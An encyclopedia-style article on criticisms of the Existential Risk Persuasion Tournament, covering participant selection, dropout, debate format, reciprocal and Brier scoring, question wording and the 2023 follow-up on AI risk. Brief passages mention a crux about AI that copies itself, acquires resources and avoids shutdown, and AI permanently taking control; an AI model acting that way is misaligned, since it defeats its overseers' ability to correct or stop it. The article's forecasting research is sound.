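# Criticism of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

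## What was the tournament, and who has criticised it?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise on the chance that humanity will suffer a global catastrophe or go extinct by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them, ran it online from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI), or "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They wrote down probabilities, explained them and spent some months trying to persuade one another. FRI published the results in July 2023. The specialists and the superforecasters still disagreed widely, most of all about AI. Readers have since argued over how much of that gap reflects a real difference of judgement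 and how much came from the way FRI chose, rewarded and questioned the participants.

### Why FRI ran it

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, explained the motives for the tournament in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the summer of 2021, Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, applied for a grant to collect forecasts of long-run risks. The philosopher Toby Ord's recent book, *The Precipice*, included a table of estimates for such risks, among them a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the following century. Many people cited the table, but it contained only one person's guesses. COVID-19 had also drawn attention to pandemics, and some people claimed to have predicted it.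 Karger and Tetlock could find no survey that had asked a large group the same carefully defined questions about all these risks.

The organisers also wanted to learn how to run a tournament on existential risk. Three months before the start, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A normal tournament works because forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to be paid. Karger also told the interviewer that most evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability lies between 20% and 80%, whereas the probability of extinction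 might be one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Who took part

The superforecasters had earned the name by doing well on questions about foreign elections, protests or the price of gold, most of which would be resolved within two years. FRI hoped to learn, among other things, whether that skill extends to forecasts that run to the end of the century.

To find experts, FRI wrote to people in university laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI took more AI specialists than climate specialists because it had more questions about AI. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, made up of experts who were willing to give up four months and not representative of experts in general. About 42% of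 the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage of the report that a reader quoted in a comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

FRI's own pages variously list the 169 participants as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, or as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The first split must be right, because 88 superforecasters gave forecasts on the question about extinction from AI, which everyone had to answer, along with 27 AI specialists and 44 other experts. FRI also put similar questions to a sample of the general public, who took no part in the debates.

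### How it worked

In the first stage, each participant forecast alone. In the second, FRI put superforecasters in some teams and experts from all the fields in others, and asked the members to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third, it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the two groups began to argue with each other. In the fourth, participants read other teams' forecasts and written summaries and could revise again. FRI asked for reasons as well as numbers throughout, and Karger says the resulting text runs to more than five million words.

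The tournament had 59 numbered questions. All participants had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run or the state of democracy, and could choose to answer more. In its later work on accuracy, FRI counts 172 questions, presumably because many of the 59 cover several dates or quantities.

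The rewards depended on when an answer would be known. For the short-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect to do best by stating their honest probability. For the long-run questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. FRI also offered bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others. However, it chose to headline the participants' own beliefs about the long-run risks, which Karger describes as unincentivised.

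### What they forecast

In the XPT, "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. FRI spent about six months on such definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

FRI did not ask for forecasts of catastrophe or extinction from climate change, because climate experts advised that the damage would come too slowly to reach the threshold within the five-year limit and thought extinction from it extremely unlikely. FRI asked about climate only in the shorter-run questions.

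The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that row's subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
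| Extinction from a non-human cause, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost identical |

FRI wrote in its announcement that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios are nearly the same. The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear war. Karger drew attention to the last row. If experts simply gave higher numbers for every danger, they would have done so for asteroids too, where the geological record supplies a base rate. They did not, which suggests that the dispute is about risks without such a record.

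The published confidence intervals make these figures look more certain than they are. One reader of the announcement noticed that, for total extinction risk, the top of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only twice the bottom. Another replied that the interval is for the group's median. It estimates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar forecasters, and does not include how unsure each forecaster was.

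FRI also reported that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, and that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Much of the criticism began with this lack of persuasion.

Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024, 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* presented the figures as recent, and a reader objected that they were outdated and misleading.

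### The first reactions, July 2023

The working paper ran to more than 750 pages, and most people learned about it from someone else's summary. Two pieces from that July shaped the discussion. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part as a superforecaster, described his experience on the forum LessWrong and criticised the experts' level of expertise, the incentives, the software and the number of questions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has a high estimate of AI risk, asked whether one may still disagree with a panel like this. In the opening of his essay, also released in audio as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), he described the failure to converge more strongly than FRI had: "No amount of discussion could change minds on either side." The newsletter *AI #21* also included a section on the tournament that month.

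People commented on all of these, and on FRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of them had only read the results. Their objections, such as the worry that a question's format raises or lowers the answers, rest on the published report, so anyone can check them there regardless of who raised them.

Participants' comments are almost the only evidence from outside FRI of what the debates were like, and later criticism relies heavily on them. Perhaps a dozen of the 169 participants have described the tournament in public. Most used pseudonyms, so the same person may appear on two sites, and nobody can confirm what they say about their own role. They were also self-selected. Many commented under an essay that had just cast doubt on the tournament, and participants who found the tournament unremarkable had little reason to join in.

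The comments under the Astral Codex Ten essay need to be read with care. One commenter reported having been counted as a superforecaster and added "I'm really not". If true, this would damage the project's central comparison, between superforecasters and experts. But the commenter presented it as their understanding, had not read the full paper, and said they did not know what had happened in other groups. Another commenter was not entirely sure they had been in the same tournament. They answered the first round, stopped during the second, and did not know whether FRI had used their answers. They can explain why someone would leave, but they never saw the stage in which experts and superforecasters met.

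Even people who stayed to the end saw only a small part of the tournament. One participant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, so members often could not tell how expert their teammates were. Reports from different teams also conflict. McCluskey thought the sceptics about AI had not looked closely enough at the subject. A participant on Astral Codex Ten broadly agreed with McCluskey's critique but from the opposite side, having found that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of machine learning. Both may be right about the people they met, but neither can tell which experience was typical.

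The accounts deserve more trust where they agree across that divide, because these critics had no common side to defend. McCluskey and the critic of the AI-concerned camp both complained that the tournament spread people too thinly or gave them no good way to find the source of a disagreement. So did a biology expert who thought the superforecasters were too relaxed about engineered diseases.

### Reviewers, organisers and results, 2023 to 2025

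Outside the forums, some researchers were already using the tournament's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, adopts the XPT forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes, though it warns that they are not necessarily correct. Flaws in the tournament could therefore affect other people's calculations.

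A year after the results, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, released two formal reviews: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), dated 29 July, and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), dated 1 August. One of the reviewers' requests was for fuller statistical inference. Such reviewers can judge the design and the statistics, but they know no more than other readers about what happened inside the teams.

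Karger, who as an administrator could read every team's conversations, answered the main criticisms in the September 2024 interview. An organiser has an obvious interest in defending the project, so Karger's concessions are the most useful part. Karger agreed that the recruitment of experts had been somewhat ad hoc, that FRI should have asked fewer questions, and that a more structured debate would have helped. But Karger still considered the tournament's forecasts the best reference forecasts that anyone had gathered on the subject from people who disagree.

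In 2025 the *International Journal of Forecasting* published a version of the study under a new title, "Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk". That September the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released the first evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the tournament. By then the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on them overall. All 38 were near-term questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen, so they test the forecasters' skill but not the figures in the table above. FRI's notice, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, drew no comments on the forum where people had argued at length over the original results.

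## Why did so few participants change their minds?

Avital Morris, an FRI researcher, later wrote that the organisers had expected the debates to bring the two groups to similar probabilities. On extinction from AI, where the groups differed most, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. McCluskey noticed in the published figures that AI specialists had moved somewhat closer to the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had also become more sceptical, so the gap must have narrowed only because the specialists lowered their estimates.

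Participants have mostly blamed little effort, many dropouts and a poor format. If they are right, the better-run debate that FRI held in 2023 should have produced more agreement.

### Effort

The commenter who doubted their own standing as a superforecaster gave the harshest account. Only about a third of that person's group joined the discussion, and one member believed humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant complained of careless answers. Some people gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One forecaster, asked how many future humans will ever live, gave a number below 100. Someone else, probably on a different team, had seen equally baffling answers.

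The participant who described the impossible answers did not know whether FRI had removed them. Although a few absurd numbers hardly affect a median, they harm debate because a person who has not thought about an answer gives teammates no argument to respond to.

One of the more diligent participants recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and trying harder than others to write clear notes. As this person remembered it, teammates usually took more than a week to give feedback, and by then the participant had forgotten their own reasoning and had only the notes to go by. Other people's notes often seemed hasty and were hard to read. The participant gradually lost motivation and contributed less than they had meant to.

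Some participants had better experiences. One found most of the best discussions in the later stages, which people who left early missed. An expert who commented on McCluskey's essay had persuaded "quite a few people" to raise their estimates, by mentioning considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions, though this expert thought the overall change was small. McCluskey's most surprising change of mind happened similarly. Someone suggested that an alien invasion would count as a non-human cause of extinction, the organisers confirmed it, and McCluskey's estimate for such causes rose from 0.01% to 2%. So participants could change their estimates a lot when they learned something new, but neither account describes anyone giving up a view they had already thought through.

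Low effort is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds.

### Who left and who stayed

A reader of FRI's announcement cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates apply to the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained, and the ratio of superforecasters to experts rose from almost even to nearly two to one.

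The count of forecasts on extinction from AI includes 71 experts (27 AI specialists and 44 others), so FRI seems to have kept the forecasts of many people who later left. Experts who dropped out during the second stage never debated the superforecasters, and their early forecasts would have helped keep the experts' median the same whatever happened in the debates. Attrition could therefore make a group look more stubborn than its remaining members were. It cannot explain why active participants who stayed did not change their forecasts.

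McCluskey guessed that the superforecasters' majority put mild peer pressure on the specialists. Superforecasters made up more than half of those answering almost any question, and an even larger share on some optional ones. On the size of the largest AI training run, forecasts came from 33 superforecasters, 2 AI specialists and 5 other experts. With only two specialists, either one could also move their group's median a long way by dropping out or changing their forecast.

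Peer pressure of this kind would have pulled the experts towards the superforecasters. It might explain why the experts moved at all, but not why the gap stayed wide. If it affected them, the two groups really disagreed even more than their final estimates suggest. FRI could test for it by comparing the merged teams, since experts should have lowered their estimates more on teams where superforecasters outnumbered active experts by a wider margin.

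The reader who cited the dropout rates also suggested that the experts who signed up and stayed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, since forecasting tournaments are an odd use of spare time for most experts, though not for superforecasters. That openness might also make them receptive to the argument that humanity could go extinct this century. The reader proposed testing all participants for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include openness, and expected the people most worried about AI to score highest on it. FRI could also recruit a third group, such as academics in unrelated fields, who would find taking part just as demanding and just as strange. If they too gave high estimates, that would suggest that people inclined to worry are more likely to take part.

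FRI can also check this without recruiting new participants. Everyone forecast alone in the first stage, so FRI can compare the first-stage estimates of the experts who later left with those of the experts who stayed. If the experts who left gave lower estimates of risk, those who remained for the debates were more worried, on the whole, than the full group FRI had recruited. If the two groups' estimates were similar, only the decision to sign up could have had the effect the reader described.

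The conjecture better explains why experts began with high estimates than why they kept them. People open to unusual ideas should be easier to persuade, though perhaps not when the other side is defending the conventional view. Experts' other work also helps explain the dropout rate. Morris lists keeping busy professionals through "a demanding multi-month marathon" among the practical lessons of the tournament. One participant cited having made a commitment, wanting more forecasting in the world, and the money as reasons for staying.

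### The format

Karger now agrees that 59 questions were too many. The organisers asked each participant to focus on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as when AI that was not aligned with human aims would become dangerous, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

A biology expert admitted to having little to contribute on AI and so going along with everyone else's predictions. An argument about AI could have changed that expert's forecast only by first persuading the people whose predictions the expert had copied.

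More time would not have helped much. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but by McCluskey's account the discussion had produced most of its value after a couple of weeks. Participants later spent a lot of time writing summaries for other teams and reading theirs, but the summaries McCluskey's team received rarely contained anything important it had missed.

The debates took place in writing, on a website that McCluskey found too complicated. Participants had to work through many pages to find new comments, and forecasts entered in the wrong order were often invisible to teammates. Damien Laird, another participant, had often had conversations that taught both people something and changed their views, but could not think of one that had happened in a comment thread. Laird wanted to set up a chat server and hold calls, but accepted that calls would be hard to organise and would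 make the exchanges much harder for researchers to analyse. The participant who had spent 90 minutes on one forecast would have preferred teams of three to five people instead of a dozen. Someone else wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn, which is plausible because the two groups had debated separately before they met.

Organisers can fix those problems, but the biology expert also faced one that is harder to remove. This expert thought biological catastrophes were more likely than the superforecasters did, because advances in synthetic biology have created new ways to kill large numbers of people. The expert blamed the failure to convince anyone partly on the tournament's policy about information hazards, which are details that could help someone do harm. The strongest evidence on this subject may be what a careful person will not post. The superforecasters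 may therefore have given their low estimates for engineered diseases without hearing the full case, and outsiders cannot judge how strong that case was.

### A second attempt, under better conditions

One participant thought the online system worked well enough when people differed only in degree, but failed on AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals. FRI had noticed this too and arranged a follow-up for April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show they can state each other's views fairly and then look together for evidence that would change their minds.

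FRI recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Their recruitment was partly a response to critics who had said that the XPT lacked experts able to make a compelling case.

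The project lasted eight weeks and dealt only with AI. The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a one-hour call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and a written forum, and paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

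All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those from the XPT.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

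Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence. Among the sceptics, even mild convergence depends on the choice of average, because their median rose while their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent progress in AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators had begun to react. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like it came from a debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. FRI had no comparison group that read the news for two months without discussions, so the debates themselves may have had almost no effect.

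The two sides seem to have known each other's main arguments. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' list of sceptical arguments closely resembled the sceptics' own, and both included the difficulty of killing every last person and the weakness of long theoretical arguments without evidence. The match was about as good in the other direction. This is decent evidence against the idea that the sceptics had never understood the case for worry. It is weaker evidence than passing the "ideological Turing test" Morris had proposed for such projects. In that test, a person tries to state an opposing view so well that nobody can tell them from a believer. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

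In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that people had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and that there was no evidence 1,000 hours would have made them agree. The concerned participants spent fewer hours, with half of them putting in 31 or less. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is also no evidence that it would fail. But critics of the XPT had asked for moderators, calls, better-informed opponents and a single topic, and FRI provided all of these with almost no effect.

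The main objection is that FRI chose the sceptics for being sceptical. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant in the XPT argued that the two projects together show that arguments about AI risk do not persuade the typical superforecaster, since neither a broad group under poor conditions nor, later, a more sceptical group under good conditions had changed their minds. A member of the concerned group replied that failing to convince people selected for confident disagreement is very different evidence from failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. One of the sceptics, a domain expert, thought the result was still informative, because even people who start with low estimates could have raised them by a few points if they had found flaws in their early thinking.

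The objection is right about the typical superforecaster. FRI left out those who had given 1% or more in the XPT, who were the most likely to be undecided. A random sample would settle the question better. Still, the selection was less extreme than it sounds, because the median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, much nearer to the sceptics' 0.10% than to the concerned group's 25%.

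### Where the disagreement lay

The search for cruxes helps explain why talking had so little effect. The participants and FRI proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI asked for quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether, by 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

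Part of the reason is that a sceptic whose estimates are consistent must think a large change of mind unlikely. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% but also expects a 20% chance of seeing evidence that would raise the figure to 1%. Their estimate should already be at least 0.2%, because a fifth of 1% is 0.2%. The fact that most sceptics did not change their minds therefore does not by itself show that they were being unreasonable.

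The groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. That may be true, but the thousand-year question also counted outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. Both the time span and the threshold for harm changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the agreement.

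Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two sides disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion can help each side understand the other's starting points, but it produces little new evidence for choosing between them.

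The organisers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the stalemate is easier to explain if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that people did this more freely on questions so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the difference between long-run and short-run forecasts would also appear if these people sincerely expected the danger to come later.

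The follow-up found one sign that people weigh evidence according to who accepts it. For both groups, one of the more informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change to mean their peers had learned something surprising, though they do not rule out simple deference.

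## Did the scoring and the questions distort the forecasts?

Discussion changed few forecasts, but financial incentives and the wording of the questions can also affect them. Some critics think the tournament's set-up inflated the estimates of AI risk, and others think it lowered them.

### Rewarding a forecast that nobody can check

In an ordinary tournament, the organisers can score each forecast by its squared error. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance loses 0.01 if it does not happen and 0.81 if it does. The outcome of a question about extinction by 2100 will not be known in time to score the forecasts this way, so reciprocal scoring measures the error against other people's forecasts. In the version that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022, the organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can then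 give feedback within days.

Scoring participants' own forecasts by how close they come to the other group's median could encourage conformity. Suppose a participant believes the risk is 10% but expects that median to be 1%. Reporting 10% would bring a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 and reporting 1% would bring none, so the participant would expect to earn less by answering honestly. McCluskey, who understood the tournament to work this way, thought the rule encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from relying on evidence that is hard to put into words or verify.

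In fact, FRI asked participants on the long-run questions for their own probability and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so the participant in the example could report a belief of 10% and predict a median of 1% without hurting their score. McCluskey's charge is therefore much weaker than it first looks. It still has some force because McCluskey was an unusually attentive participant and still described the rule differently. Others may also have thought that FRI was scoring their own forecasts, which would have given them the same reason to conform as if it were true.

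The separation also has a drawback, because nothing rewarded forecasters for reporting their own beliefs honestly. Karger's description of the AI forecasts as unincentivised fits the design better than FRI's promotion of them as the first incentivised public forecasts from superforecasters on the subject.

FRI defends the method partly on theoretical grounds. Karger and colleagues argue that, under the right ground rules, each team's best strategy is to study the question and give its best guess, because it expects the other team to do the same. The argument fails if participants can collude or take a shortcut instead of studying the question, so they must not know the other team's starting beliefs. It is doubtful that the XPT met this condition, because the question documents included well-known estimates of AI risk, and participants could guess that the experts would be more worried than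 the superforecasters.

Reciprocal scoring also has some experimental support. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a study in which 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to give their opinion, to earn money under an ordinary proper scoring rule, or to earn money by predicting superforecasters' answers (reciprocal scoring). People under reciprocal scoring were more accurate than those who only gave an opinion. They were slightly less accurate than those under ordinary scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as that group did.

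So the method can motivate people to make an effort. But those respondents were predicting the forecasts of a group with a proven record, on questions whose answers the researchers could check. A commenter on Alexander's essay objected that success on such questions cannot validate the method on questions that can't be checked. Karger and colleagues partly concede this, warning that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

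McCluskey doubted that the rewards mattered much. FRI's recruitment notice had offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for months of work on dozens of questions. McCluskey thought these incentives were weak enough that either a sincere wish to be accurate or dogmatism might have prevailed. One motive McCluskey thought of late in the tournament was that someone might rescore the forecasts in 2050. A good result would be rare proof of long-range forecasting skill, perhaps valuable enough for someone to revive the forecaster from cryonic suspension.

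### Are good predictors of opinion good predictors of extinction?

FRI also used reciprocal scores to look for the most credible forecasters. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. FRI suggested giving the lower estimates more weight if these scores also track accuracy about the distant future.

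There are good reasons to doubt that condition. FRI itself noted that the superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but no better at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

Squared-error scoring may also have favoured low estimates. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so when predicting other people's forecasts, worried participants would tend to guess higher than sceptics. If the median forecast is 1%, a guess of 10% is ten times too high and loses 0.0081, while a guess of 0.01% is a hundred times too low but loses only about 0.0001. If the Forecasting Research Institute applied a squared-error rule to these predictions, sceptics could have scored better without understanding others any better. The institute found no correlation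 between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the early results don't show which group judged that risk better.

### Skill at small probabilities

Squared error causes a similar problem for the superforecasters' credentials. Another commenter on Alexander's essay, who had once managed superforecasters, pointed out that they earned the title through their Brier scores, which barely distinguish between small probabilities. The table compares the expected penalty for two mistakes under the Brier score and under a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

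| True probability | Forecast | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |

The logarithmic score penalizes the two mistakes about equally. Under the Brier score, the penalty for underestimating a 1% risk by a factor of ten is less than a hundredth of the penalty for the mistake about the coin toss. Even the central dispute of the XPT makes almost no difference to the Brier score. If the true chance of extinction from AI were 3%, as the median specialist thought, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% would worsen their expected score by only about 0.0007.

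The commenter also argued that luck could protect people who round small probabilities down to zero. They wrote that someone who rounds 10% to zero has a 50% chance of getting through ten such questions without a penalty. The correct figure is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power), and over a hundred questions it is close to zero. The commenter's point is stronger for events with a 1% chance. Someone who calls a hundred such events impossible has a 37% chance of avoiding any penalty, and in that case would score slightly better than someone who had correctly said 1% each time.

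The organisers knew about this weakness. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommended logarithmic scoring for tournaments on existential risk, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability can never recover from the penalty if it happens. But earlier tournaments had already selected the superforecasters without this rule. The objection removes one reason to trust them to tell 1% from 0.1%, though it gives no reason to think their estimates were too low, and the experts had no track record at such probabilities either.

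### Percentages, odds and other people's numbers

FRI's survey of the public suggests that wording can greatly affect forecasts. People who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction. Others, who saw different examples of probabilities and answered in odds, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. One reader of FRI's announcement asked whether the experts' high figures for AI might also be an artefact of how the questions were asked.

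The format and the examples both changed, so the survey cannot show which of them mattered. The reader blamed the format, since people usually see odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another commenter suspected the examples and proposed swapping them, so that some people would see percentages with the tiny risk of dying by lightning and others would see odds with a coin toss.

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, replying in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, admitted that the team had not thought much about this effect and was surprised by its size. The employee expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed but replied that an effect a thousand times weaker than the one in the survey would still be huge.

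Some of the tournament's answers support the employee. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the experts' median for extinction from a non-human cause was 0.004%, so the percentage format did not stop either group from entering very small numbers. It could still have doubled or tripled some estimates, which matters because the two groups' forecasts on AI differ by a factor of eight.

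The employee said in 2023 that FRI had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities, a subject researchers had hardly studied. A year later, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody yet knew how to elicit such forecasts well.

The question documents may also have influenced people. They listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. The critic of the percentage format thought these had drawn the experts towards 5% and that superforecasters were better at resisting. A participant who put the risk at 22% suspected the opposite effect, that many people took Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the researcher Joe Carlsmith as the "doomer" position and did not want to seem even crazier by going higher.

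Both could be right, because an anchor raises forecasts that would have been below it and lowers those that would have been above it. The net effect on a group's median depends on how many forecasts would have been on each side, and FRI could measure this effect by showing the list to a random half of the participants. FRI had shown earlier estimates on purpose. Karger and colleagues had planned to use Ord's figures as a benchmark, to stop the participants from becoming insular. However, Ord's estimates covered a broader outcome, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a period ending in 2120.

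Another participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith had multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that people will be able to build dangerous systems and the chance that they will then have strong incentives to do so. The participant speculated that this structure tends to produce answers near 5% whatever the facts, because people who cannot picture a step clearly give it a probability of about 50%. Four steps at 50% multiply to about 6%, and five to about 3%.

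### What counted as extinction

Many superforecasters gave low figures for extinction because the definition was so strict. One explained that to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, AI would have to hunt down desert nomads, Amazonian tribes and billionaires in bunkers. This superforecaster still put the chance of extinction from AI at about 3%, including by unknown methods, but didn't think it could be higher. Several teams made similar arguments, and one noted that two million people live in the Sahara.

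The high threshold for extinction certainly lowered the estimates, but it explains little of the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters. The specialists' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was eight times the superforecasters'. For an AI catastrophe, which requires the death of only a tenth of humanity, it was still nearly six times as high.

Critics had a better case about what the definitions left out. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing many people, that would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the XPT's definitions. One reader guessed that estimates for such "existential" outcomes would fall between those for extinction and catastrophe. They could be higher than both, since people can lose control without dying. Another reader wanted questions about world dictatorship and about when humans would lose control, which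 might happen long before any deaths. A contributor to FRI's write-up of the AI results guessed that the organisers had chosen extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define. The 2023 follow-up used a wider definition, but it still required extinction or a lasting collapse.

The tournament had no questions about catastrophe from climate change, which disappointed some readers, one of whom had expected climate to top the list. The omission prevents a comparison with other risks, but deaths from climate change would still have counted towards catastrophe from any cause if enough of them fell within five years. FRI also kept questions about catastrophes from engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about information hazards. It asked about them once, in a survey after the tournament, so participants never debated those forecasts.

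The participant who dropped out during the second stage complained that the tournament felt "a bit like a push poll", a survey that tries to influence the people it questions. This person felt that having to express the same general scepticism repeatedly put pressure on them to treat extinction as a serious possibility. The complaint has some basis in psychology. Karger and colleagues themselves note that people give too much weight to a tiny probability once a question draws attention to it. They also warn that people's probabilities for the parts of an event can add up to more than their probability for the whole.

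The results do not look much like those of a successful push poll, though. The superforecasters became more sceptical about AI as the tournament went on. Their median forecasts for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and non-human causes add up to less than 0.5%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians need not add up, and the total covers causes that FRI did not list, but there is no sign that asking about each danger separately inflated those forecasts.

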